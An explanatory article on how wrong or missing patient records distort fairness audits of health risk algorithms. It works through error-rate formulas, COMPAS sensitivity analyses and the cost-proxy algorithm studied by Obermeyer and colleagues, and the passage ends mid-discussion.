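# Measurement Error and Missing Data in Fairness Audits of Health Algorithms

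## What a fairness audit measures and how health data can mislead it

Hospitals, insurers and public health services use algorithms to estimate which patients are likely to fall ill, return to hospital or die. Staff use the estimates to decide who gets a test, a bed or a follow-up call. A fairness audit compares how well such an algorithm works for different groups of patients, such as women and men, or Black and white patients. The auditor takes the algorithm's outputs for past patients, compares them with the outcomes in those patients' records, and calculates the errors separately for each group. Machine-learning researchers also call this disaggregated evaluation.

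Fairness audits rely on patient records, which can be wrong or incomplete. Records omit conditions that no doctor diagnosed, some devices are less accurate on some patients, and clerks sometimes leave the race field blank. When these errors and gaps are more common in one group than in another, an auditor can find a disparity that does not exist or miss one that does.

### A risk model and its error rates

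Consider a hypothetical but typical hospital model that estimates each discharged patient's probability of heart failure within a year. Its inputs, called predictors, are age, blood pressure, body mass index, blood tests and earlier diagnoses. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and that the auditor later judges it by. Here, the label is a diagnosis code for heart failure entered within twelve months. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a nurse calls patients at home if their score is above a threshold the hospital picks, say 0.2. The group attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups in the audit, which in this example are group 1 and group 2.

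For 1,000 patients in group 1, the results look like this.

| Group 1 | Heart failure within a year | No heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 70 | 90 |
| Score below the threshold | 30 | 810 |

The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the model misses, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who fall ill, 70 of 160, or 44%. Calibration compares the scores, before any threshold is applied, with how often patients fall ill. Among patients with a score of 0.15, about 15 in 100 should develop heart failure, and the same match should hold at every other score. The table allows only a crude check of calibration, which is that the average score should be close to 0.1 because 100 of the 1,000 patients fell ill.

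Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, a review of fairness definitions for health, write these measures as conditional probabilities. Let Y be the outcome (1 for heart failure), S the score, D the decision (1 for flagged) and G the group. Then for each group g:

- the false negative rate is P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g);
- the false positive rate is P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g);
- the positive predictive value is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g);
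- calibration by group requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s at every score s.

Equalized odds requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in group 2 develop heart failure, and that the model flags 140 of them along with 80 of the other 800. The false negative rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 10%, as in group 1, so equalized odds holds. But the positive predictive value is 140 of 220, or 64%, against 44% in group 1, because heart failure is twice as common in group 2. Gao and colleagues explain that a model can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups only under very restrictive conditions. One of them is that the outcome be equally common in all groups, which is not true of many diseases.

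An auditor therefore has to choose measures according to which mistake does more damage. If a missed case means no treatment, the false negative rate matters most. For a screening test in a crowded emergency department, both the false negative and false positive rates matter, because false alarms send people for tests they do not need. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of the literature from 2014 to 2024, found 63 metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care, and the review concluded that the field relies too heavily on metrics that change when someone moves the threshold. All the measures above except calibration change in this way.

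A fairness audit would be hard to interpret even with perfect data. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that when illness and its risk factors differ between groups, even the most accurate possible model will usually have different error rates for those groups. So a gap in error rates does not prove that a model is unfair, and equal rates are poor evidence that it is fair. If the data are bad, the measured error rates may also be wrong.

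### How a medical record comes about

A record begins when a clerk registers a patient, and it grows with each visit. A clinician orders a test and a laboratory returns a value. Someone enters a diagnosis code so that the hospital can bill for the visit, and much else goes into free-text notes. Patients supply some information themselves, such as family history and often race or ethnicity. Insurers keep separate data, called claims, with one entry for each request for payment. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) stress in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* that electronic health record systems were designed for billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping, and were only later used for research.

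A health record has no test order without a visit, no result without an order, and often no diagnosis without a result. A diagnosis code is thus fairly good evidence that a patient has the disease, though clinicians sometimes enter one for a disease they merely want to rule out. The absence of a code is much weaker evidence that the patient is healthy. Similarly, a doctor who writes that a patient is homeless probably has reason to, but notes that don't mention housing may mean only that nobody asked.

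Access to care therefore shapes the data. People who often see doctors collect more diagnoses than equally ill people who do not, an effect epidemiologists call informed presence. This happens even where care is free. *Missing by omission* (Goyder, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes how people in deprived parts of the United Kingdom more often go without a diagnosis of high blood pressure or raised cholesterol, and how those gaps carry over into the records that algorithm developers use. Circumstances in hospital also affect what staff record. *Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of intensive care staff who let a patient sleep through a night-time blood sugar check because they would have to find an interpreter. Some patients never enter the data, such as those who die of a cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. However, disadvantaged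 groups do not always have thinner records. In one American intensive care database, also cited by El Mir and colleagues, staff measured blood sugar somewhat more often in Black and Hispanic patients than in equally ill white patients.

### Wrong values

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Random error scatters readings around the true value, as when a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure three times in ten minutes and gets three different numbers. Systematic error shifts readings in one direction, as when a badly adjusted cuff adds 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure) to every reading. Error in a category is usually called misclassification, as when a patient has heart failure but no diagnosis code for it.

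Differential error is measurement error whose size or direction differs between groups. For example, pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, more often read falsely high on dark skin. The term has another, older meaning in epidemiology. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* defines differential error as error that depends on the outcome, as when people who have fallen ill remember their past diet differently from people who have not. In a fairness audit, the relevant dependence is on group, although error can depend on both group and outcome.

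Random error may cancel out in an average, but it does not in labels, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that random label error raises a model's measured error without necessarily lowering its real performance, and mentions chest X-ray collections in which the labels were least reliable for the oldest patients. In such data, a model that worked equally well for old and young patients would look worse for the old.

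A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for one that nobody measured. It can be exact and still be wrong for the purpose, because it measures something else. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) distinguishes this problem from that of an oximeter, which measures the right quantity inaccurately. The best-known example of a misleading proxy comes from a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it.

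### Missing values

When values are missing altogether, statisticians ask what determined their absence. Let V be a value that some patients lack, such as blood pressure, and let O be the data recorded for every patient. The missingness indicator R equals 1 if V is recorded and 0 if it is missing. Some papers use the opposite coding, including *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025). There are three possibilities for what determines R.

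- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(R = 1 | V, O) = P(R = 1). Whether the value is there has nothing to do with any data, seen or unseen. Austin, White and colleagues (2021), in *Missing Data in Clinical Research*, give the example of a blood sample that the laboratory loses or damages.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(R = 1 | V, O) = P(R = 1 | O). Missingness depends only on data that the analyst has. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young people without heart disease, who also tend to have lower pressure. If age and heart disease are the only reasons, then among patients of the same age and heart health the missing readings resemble the recorded ones.
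- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** P(R = 1 | V, O) still depends on V. A doctor who can see that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh the patient and record a body mass index, so the value itself influences whether it gets into the record.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) point out in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the term "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many people. Data can be MAR even when patients with and without a value differ greatly, as long as other recorded variables account for the differences. Whether data are MAR therefore depends on which variables the dataset includes. If clinicians order a test less often for group 2, the missing results can be MAR if the analyst knows who belongs to group 2, but may be missing not at random (MNAR) if the dataset lacks the group attribute.

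Data can be missing for a social reason and still be missing at random in the technical sense. For example, if staff skipped checks because they had no interpreter, a dataset that records each patient's language can account for the gaps. El Mir and colleagues argue that health data are essentially never missing at random. Their argument is much stronger for causes that no dataset contains, such as a short-staffed night shift or a doctor's unease with a patient.

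Analysts can sometimes reject MCAR, for example when they notice that older patients have more readings, but they cannot tell MAR from MNAR with the data they hold. *Nonignorable missing data*, a textbook section, illustrates why with an imagined population whose mean systolic blood pressure is 150 mmHg. The chance that a reading is recorded rises from 65% at a pressure of 100 to 100% at a pressure of 200. About 12% of readings are missing. The recorded readings average 151.6 and the missing ones 138.6, so the data are MNAR. But an analyst has only the recorded readings, and a population with a mean of 151.6 whose doctors skipped 12% of patients at random would produce the same ones.

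The argument holds in general. A full description of the data consists of the distribution of O and R, the distribution of V among patients who have a value, P(V | O, R = 1), and the distribution of V among those who lack one, P(V | O, R = 0). The dataset supplies only the first two. Under MAR the third equals the second, and under MNAR it does not, so the dataset cannot show which assumption is correct. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well and differs only in its predictions for the unseen values. Choosing between them therefore requires clinical judgement about which mechanism is plausible, or measuring V in some of the patients who lack a value.

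### Harm to the model and harm to the audit

Bad data can damage a model in training, so that it gives some patients the wrong score, and can also distort an audit's comparison between groups, whatever the quality of the model. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, make this distinction for labels, and it is just as useful for predictors and the group attribute. The two problems need different remedies. Better audit data can expose a bad model but do not improve it, and a hospital that retrains its model on better labels cannot demonstrate the improvement if it audits against the old ones.

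Errors in the label distort both the model and the audit. If the records of some heart failure patients lack the diagnosis code, the model learns to score similar patients low, and the auditor then counts those low scores as correct.

Errors in a predictor mainly harm the model rather than the audit. If blood pressure readings are too low in group 2 and this lowers the group's risk scores, an auditor with a sound label will correctly find more missed cases in that group, though the audit will not reveal the cause. The audit itself goes wrong when its predictor data differ from the data the model receives in daily use. For example, an auditor who drops every patient with a missing blood test judges the model only on patients with fuller records.

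A wrong or missing entry for a patient's group affects the model's scores only if the model uses group as a predictor, but it always affects the audit. Patients recorded in the wrong group mix the two groups' results, and patients with no recorded group drop out of the comparison.

### Why a faulty label can pass

The two harms can also hide each other. In group 2, the records showed 200 cases of heart failure, and the model missed 60. Suppose another 100 patients in the group developed heart failure with unusual symptoms and were never diagnosed. The model learned from earlier records with the same gap, so it gives such patients low scores and flags only 10 of them. The auditor counts all 100 among the 800 patients recorded as not having heart failure. The auditor therefore still computes a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, the same as in group 1, and concludes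 that equalized odds hold. But group 2 actually had 300 cases, and the model missed 150 of them, or 50%.

An algorithm can pass a calibration check even more easily. Training pushes each score towards the rate of the *recorded* outcome among similar patients. If clinicians diagnose only two in three cases in group 2, patients in that group with a true risk of 30% get scores near 20%. The auditor finds the diagnosis in 20% of their records and sees perfect agreement. More data or a better algorithm would only bring the scores closer to the recorded rate. Pfohl and colleagues state that when data are biased, a model that accurately predicts what the records contain will make errors about the real population, and nobody can detect those errors in the same records without knowing how the bias arose.

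An audit can sometimes detect a faulty label. If clinicians miss cases in group 2 by chance, the recorded cases are a fair sample of all cases, so the lowered scores show up as a higher false negative rate even while calibration looks perfect. But an auditor who has only the records cannot tell whether the undiagnosed patients resemble the diagnosed ones, because the records show them as healthy. *Predictably unequal*, an article on clinical prediction and health disparities, treats label bias as the exception among the ways a model can fail a subgroup. Checking performance group by group will generally expose the others, but recognising label bias takes outside knowledge of how the data were produced.

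## Calculating how wrong outcome records change an audit's result

An auditor who knows or guesses how often a group's records miss a disease or wrongly report one can calculate how far off the audit's results will be. The calculation requires one assumption and some basic probability, and it also shows why the same errors can badly distort one fairness measure and leave another unchanged.

### From true rates to observed rates

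Let Y be a patient's true outcome, as before, and let L be the label in the record. Within one group, p is the share of patients who are truly ill. Two more numbers describe the quality of the records:

- r = P(L = 1 | Y = 1), the share of true cases that have the label;
- f = P(L = 1 | Y = 0), the share of healthy patients who have it by mistake.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the model flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. FPR is the false positive rate.

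The assumption is that label errors are independent of the model's decision D, given the true outcome. Under this assumption, truly ill patients whom the model flagged are as likely to lack the label as those it missed, and healthy patients are equally likely to be wrongly labeled ill whether or not the model flagged them.

An auditor who wants the TPR computes the share of *recorded* cases that the model flagged. Some of those cases are real and some are not, so the share splits into two parts:

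P(D = 1 | L = 1) = w × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, L = 1) + (1 − w) × P(D = 1 | Y = 0, L = 1)

Here w = P(Y = 1 | L = 1) is the share of recorded cases that are real. By the assumption, L makes no difference to D once Y is fixed, so the first probability on the right is simply the TPR and the second is the FPR. Therefore

observed TPR = w × TPR + (1 − w) × FPR, where w = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The observed FPR is also a weighted average of the true TPR and the true FPR. The weight on the true TPR is the share of patients without the label who are in fact ill. When the model correctly flags one of these patients, the audit counts a false positive.

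The observed predictive value is r times the true one, plus f times the share of flagged patients who are healthy. If label errors are also unrelated to the score, calibration changes by the same formula at every score. For example, if 20% of patients with a certain score fall ill, the auditor finds the label in 0.2r + 0.8f of their records.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for the two error rates in terms of patient counts. Sherwin, who works at GE HealthCare, was prompted by a study that had tested a brain scan for one form of dementia against a set of clinical criteria. Those criteria caught only 83% of true cases and wrongly included 5% of other patients. An auditor who judges a risk model by diagnosis codes faces the same problem.

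### Missing cases in one group

In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. In each group, 200 patients are truly ill, and the model flags 160 of them along with 80 of the 800 healthy patients. The model therefore works equally well for both groups, with a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 10% and a predictive value of 67% (160 of 240).

Group A's records are perfect. Group B's records contain no false diagnoses but include only a random 60% of the true cases. Such one-sided error is realistic for some diseases. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, for instance, assumes that cancer records contain no false positives but miss some cases. Group B's data then look like this.

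| Group B | Label present | Label absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 144 (64 ill, 80 healthy) |
| Not flagged | 24 | 736 (16 ill, 720 healthy) |

The observed TPR is 96 of 120, which is still 80%, because the recorded cases are all real (w = 1) and are a random sample of all cases. But the observed FPR is 144 of 880, or 16.4%, because 64 ill patients whom the model correctly flagged now count as false alarms. The observed predictive value drops to 96 of 240, or 40%. The missing diagnoses also make the model look miscalibrated. If its scores match the patients' true risks, only 12% of group B patients with a score of 0.20 have a recorded diagnosis.

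So an auditor who compares missed-case rates finds no disparity, but one who compares false alarms, predictive values or calibration wrongly concludes that the model over-flags group B. The choice of measure, which usually follows from the clinical purpose, therefore also determines how much this kind of label error matters. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, recommends comparing missed-case rates at a fixed alarm rate for sepsis warnings, and calibration by group for predictions of death in hospital. If records omit cases at random, the sepsis comparison remains accurate but the calibration comparison does not, although hospitals record deaths much more reliably than diagnoses.

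### Correcting a disparity that does not exist

Suppose the hospital treats 16.4% as group B's true FPR and raises the group's threshold until the observed FPR falls to 10%. The effect on patients depends on the model. Say that at the new threshold it flags 130 true cases and 36 healthy patients in group B. The records contain a diagnosis for 78 of the 130, so the other 52 are counted as false positives along with the 36 healthy patients. That makes 88 of 880, or 10%, and the two groups appear to have equal FPRs. But the model now misses 70 ill patients in group B, compared with 40 before and 40 in group A.

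An auditor who checked only false alarms would report a success, but one who also checked the TPR would notice the damage, because the TPR falls to 65% in the records as well as in reality.

Trying to equalize predictive values would be worse. Group B's records include only 60% of its true cases, so its observed predictive value cannot exceed 60% even if the model flags no healthy patients. No threshold can raise it to group A's 67%.

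Recalibrating group B's scores to match the records would lower them all by 40% and cause the same kind of harm as training on incomplete labels.

### False diagnoses and rare diseases

When records also contain false diagnoses, the observed TPR is no longer accurate, and the error is largest when the disease is rare. Suppose the records identify every ill patient but also label 2% of healthy patients as ill. If 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the records show 216 cases, of which 93% are real. A model with a true TPR of 80% and FPR of 10% then has an observed TPR of 75%. If only 20 of 1,000 are ill, about 20 healthy patients are also labeled as ill, so only half of the recorded cases are real and the same model's observed TPR is 45%.

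*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a real example from outside medicine, in which an AI model labelled job advertisements as remote or not. In one set, 60 of 3,562 advertisements were for remote work. The model wrongly labelled 10 of the other 3,502 (0.3%) as remote. It correctly labelled just 16 of the remote jobs, so 10 of its 26 "remote" labels were wrong.

A fairness audit can therefore find a false gap between groups even when their records have the same error rates. If a disease affects 20% of one group and 2% of another, and clerks enter false codes equally often in both, the auditor will see a TPR of 75% in the first group and 45% in the second. Foody (2023) explains in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that the TPR is independent of how common a condition is only when the labels are perfect. Foody simulated a classifier that was right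 about 80% of positives and 80% of negatives, and judged it by labels that were 90% accurate. When one case in ten was positive, the classifier's apparent accuracy on negatives fell only to 79%, but by the formula above, its apparent TPR falls to 50%.

### When the model's decision affects the record

In an otherwise identical scenario, group B's records still contain 120 of the 200 true cases, but all 120 come from the 160 patients the model flagged. This could happen if doctors tested only flagged patients. The independence assumption then fails, because an ill patient the model missed has no chance of getting the label.

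| Group B | True value | Cases recorded at random | Only flagged cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Predictive value | 67% | 40% | 50% |
| Missed cases in the records | 40 | 24 | 0 |

The records omit as many cases as before, but the observed TPR is now 120 of 120. The audit counts all 40 patients the model missed as healthy people it correctly did not flag, so the model seems to find a larger share of the cases in group B than in group A.

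Foody also simulated dependent errors, where the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong about the same cases. When the dependence is strong, accuracy looks better than it is, whereas independent errors usually make it look worse. In an extreme run, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a standard summary of accuracy because the labels contained the same mistakes. Errors can also be dependent when no one has seen the model's output. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, in *Hierarchical Bayesian models to mitigate systematic disparities in prediction with proxy outcomes*, point out that when label errors are correlated with the predictors, predictions can be systematically off for some groups. For example, a diagnosis that doctors tend to overlook in younger women would be missing most often for patients who get low scores from a model that uses age and sex.

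### How little error it takes

An auditor who doesn't know which cases are missing can still calculate the lowest and highest values each measure could take. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, work out these bounds for one-sided errors without assuming independence. Their method can be applied to group B with cases recorded at random, where the model flagged 96 of the 120 recorded cases and another 80 cases are missing. If the model flagged none of the missing cases, the true TPR is 96 of 200, or 48%. If it flagged all of them, the TPR is 176 of 200, or 88%. The FPR lies between 8% and 18%, and the predictive value between 40% and 73%. Since group A's values all fall inside these ranges, the auditor cannot say which group the model serves better.

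Fogliato and colleagues analysed criminal justice data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The outcome of interest is a new crime, but the label is a new arrest, and the police do not catch everyone who reoffends. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Defenders of the tool answered that it was well calibrated for both. Fogliato and colleagues asked how many white defendants would need to have reoffended without being arrested to make that defence fail. To keep the analysis simple, they treated the arrest records of Black defendants as complete.

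COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and a standard statistical test found no sign that its calibration differed by race (p = 0.49). Twenty undetected reoffenders among the white defendants who scored 8 would have been enough for the test to find a significant difference. When the researchers assumed that no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were undetected, the number needed rose to 30.

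In sentencing data from Pennsylvania they found the reverse pattern, in which a risk score they had built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, just as the model in the example seems to over-flag group B. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. Another 1,001 undetected reoffenders, or 6.9% of the true total, would have been enough to account for the miscalibration.

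These figures describe the most damaging arrangement of errors that the researchers could find. All 20 hidden reoffenders had to have the same score, the one at which the two races already differed most. Fogliato and colleagues say that real errors are probably more scattered and that their bounds are likely too wide. A test result can also change from "not significant" to "significant" without a large change in calibration. So the COMPAS figure is good evidence that a pass on such a test is fragile, but weaker evidence that the tool is badly calibrated. The Pennsylvania result seems more worrying for health audits, because missing 7% of cases would not be unusual for many diagnoses.

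Their reanalysis also undermines the common excuse that unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the true rates were equal, which required 12% of all white defendants to have reoffended without being arrested. The disparities in error rates grew under most ways of dividing those people between high and low scores. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) credits Fogliato and colleagues with one of the first sensitivity analyses of this kind and extends the approach to other biases, such as selection into the data.

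### Imposing equalized odds on a faulty label

Many developers go beyond measuring disparities and force a model to satisfy a fairness criterion. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, examines what this does in health care. They first distinguish algorithmic discrimination, which comes from the scores that guide how resources are shared out, from human discrimination, which comes from what people decide given those scores. They trace algorithmic discrimination to measurement error in the outcome or the predictors, together with endogenous selection, which means that who appears in the data depends on things related to the outcome. Without these problems, they argue, algorithmic discrimination would disappear. Their definition is narrower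 than a gap in error rates, which can occur even with perfect data.

Basu and colleagues also show that requiring equalized odds can reduce bias in some circumstances but may increase algorithmic discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured. In the worked example, the model treats groups A and B alike, but the recorded FPR is 16.4% for B and 10% for A. One way to equalize the odds is to make the model worse for group A, by lowering A's threshold and then cancelling some flags at random until A also has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 16.4%. Because group A's labels are correct, its false alarms really do rise, from 80 to 131, and the model finds no more cases. Group B's true FPR is still 10%, so the constraint has created a disparity between the groups.

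Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, found a similar effect using American census data about income. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's unchanged, and trained one model without constraints and another that was required to have equal TPRs. The requirement narrowed the gap in TPRs from about five percentage points to two. But the FPR rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, and accuracy for men, whose labels were all correct, fell from 80% to 73%.

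Other results are more favorable to fairness constraints. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied a lender whose training data wrongly label some creditworthy people in a disadvantaged group as bad risks, the same one-sided error as in group B. They proved that a lender who requires equal TPRs on such data still achieves them in reality, while one who requires equal FPRs does not. Requiring the same share of approvals in each group also works, since that share does not depend on the label. Equal TPRs hold for the same reason that the TPR stayed correct in the worked example. The people still labelled good risks are a fair sample of all good risks, while those labelled bad risks include some good ones. If the errors instead consist of bad risks in the advantaged group being labelled good, requiring equal FPRs still works and requiring equal TPRs generally fails.

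Even under the criteria that still hold, the bad labels raise the threshold for both groups, which in a hospital would mean more missed patients in each. Using no constraint could be worse. In Liao and Naghizadeh's simulation with credit scores, an unconstrained lender stopped lending to Black applicants altogether at fairly low rates of label error, and every constraint they tried prevented this. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that two methods designed to equalize error rates performed better than unconstrained models when the data missed some reoffenders. The constrained models could achieve true parity between the races under some of the patterns of error they considered, while the unconstrained models could not under any.

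These findings are compatible. In the worked example, the model was sound and only the audit data were wrong, so forcing the groups to match could only do harm. Liao and Naghizadeh's lender had trained its model on the bad labels, and the constraint reduced the resulting harm. A developer who suspects label error therefore needs to know whether the model learned from the same labels, and the direction of the errors, before deciding what to equalize.

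### Working backwards to the true rates

An auditor who knows r and f can also use the formulas in reverse to solve for the true TPR and FPR. In group B, dividing the observed predictive value of 40% by 0.6 gives the true value of 67%.

Sherwin works through a case with 110 patients in which a test appears to correctly identify 76% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. If the reference standard is right about 90% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If it is right about 75% and 90% instead, the formula gives 85% and 101.5%, the second of which Sherwin reports as 1.00. A figure above 100% is impossible, so the assumed error rates cannot be exactly right for these counts unless chance or dependent errors explain the excess. Most wrong assumptions give plausible figures, so this check would not detect them.

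The independence assumption needs as much care as the error rates, because changing it can change the result. Wang and colleagues assume that the model's decision is unrelated to the true outcome among patients with the same recorded outcome. Their formula would put group B's true TPR at 55% instead of 80%. They also make the assumption used in the worked example, that label errors are unrelated to patients' features among patients with the same true outcome. If the records miss any cases, both assumptions can hold only for a model that flags ill and healthy people equally often, which would make it useless.

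An auditor can't reliably estimate r from the records alone. Fogliato and colleagues tried two published methods on the COMPAS data, using the same type of model for both. One method assumes that some defendants are certain to reoffend, and it estimated that 13% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. The other assumes that the predictors determine exactly who reoffends, and it estimated 55%. An auditor needs error rates from outside the records, for instance from clinicians who read the full charts of a sample of patients. The sample needs to include both flagged and unflagged patients from each group so that the auditor can check whether the label errors depend on the model's decision.

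## A deployed algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

An auditor who suspects a faulty label needs a second measure of the outcome, and few auditors of commercial algorithms have one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had one for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), their study of an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers were already using to choose patients for extra care. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew that its developers had used the cost of a patient's care as the label, and could look up the same patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The scores matched later costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

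### How the hospital used the score

The algorithm helped select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Because they cannot know in advance who will benefit most, they assume it will be the patients with the greatest needs. Developers build tools to predict those needs from past data. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

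The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. All had insurance, about seven in ten through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

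The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information from the patient's records to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

Cost was an understandable label. One aim of the programme was to save money, and insurers record what they pay for every patient. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

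### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

Let S be the score, C the patient's cost in the predicted year and N the number of chronic conditions that were active in that year. The score is equally calibrated for cost across races if the average of C is the same for Black and white patients at every score:

E[C | S = s, Black] = E[C | S = s, white]

The algorithm predicted cost fairly accurately for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. If anything, the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs.

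The result changed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' active chronic conditions instead of their costs. At the 97th percentile of risk score, where the hospital automatically identified patients for its care management program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more conditions than white patients at lower scores.

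Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and it was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. The gap doesn't appear in the overall averages, where Black patients cost 12% more than white patients, because they had 58% more chronic conditions.

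Suppose, for illustration, that each extra condition adds $3,600 to a patient's yearly cost. Black patients who cost $1,800 less than equally ill white patients would then need, on average, half a condition more to reach the same expected cost, and therefore the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, just as predicting incomplete diagnosis codes more accurately would not.

Since everyone in the study had insurance, lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle with transport, working hours or child care, and that some Black patients may distrust doctors or receive different treatment from them. In a randomised trial that they cite, Black patients took up more preventive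 care when they saw a Black doctor. The hospital's data could not show how much each cause contributed, but the algorithm's error would be the same whichever was responsible.

### From a gap in illness to places in the programme

To estimate how many places would go to different patients, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest white patient above a threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

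The second figure became the study's best-known number, but it is an upper estimate of what a better algorithm could achieve. The swaps used conditions recorded during the year being predicted, and no algorithm would have that information in advance. They also added only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold were very ill too. When the researchers trained an actual model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group.

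Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected for errors in the scores. Black patients accounted for 19.2% of actual enrolments. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). If it had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9%. The doctors' decisions therefore did little to offset the algorithm's error, though eligibility rules and other administrative factors also influenced who enrolled.

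### Three models that differ only in their label

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training method and the same predictors, which excluded race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the table shows the share of all costs and conditions accounted for by patients with the top 3% of scores, and the share of those patients who were Black.

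| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was better than the other two at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the differences were small for every outcome. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of the labels. Yet the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under the third model as under the first.

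The table also shows that a health system would give up little by changing the label. The top group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. Evidence suggests that care management programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put patients in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore arguably closer than total cost to the programmes' financial purpose, and the model trained on it produced a top group with about 50% more Black patients than the model trained on total cost.

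Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the predictors and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

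This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because little else changed. It is also a reason to change the label rather than impose a fairness constraint, which would have relied on the same faulty outcome.

### Whether a count of diagnoses is a fair measure of illness

A critic could object that the researchers replaced one proxy with another. They counted conditions from diagnosis codes, so if clinicians miss disease more often in Black patients, the count understates those patients' illness, as cost does.

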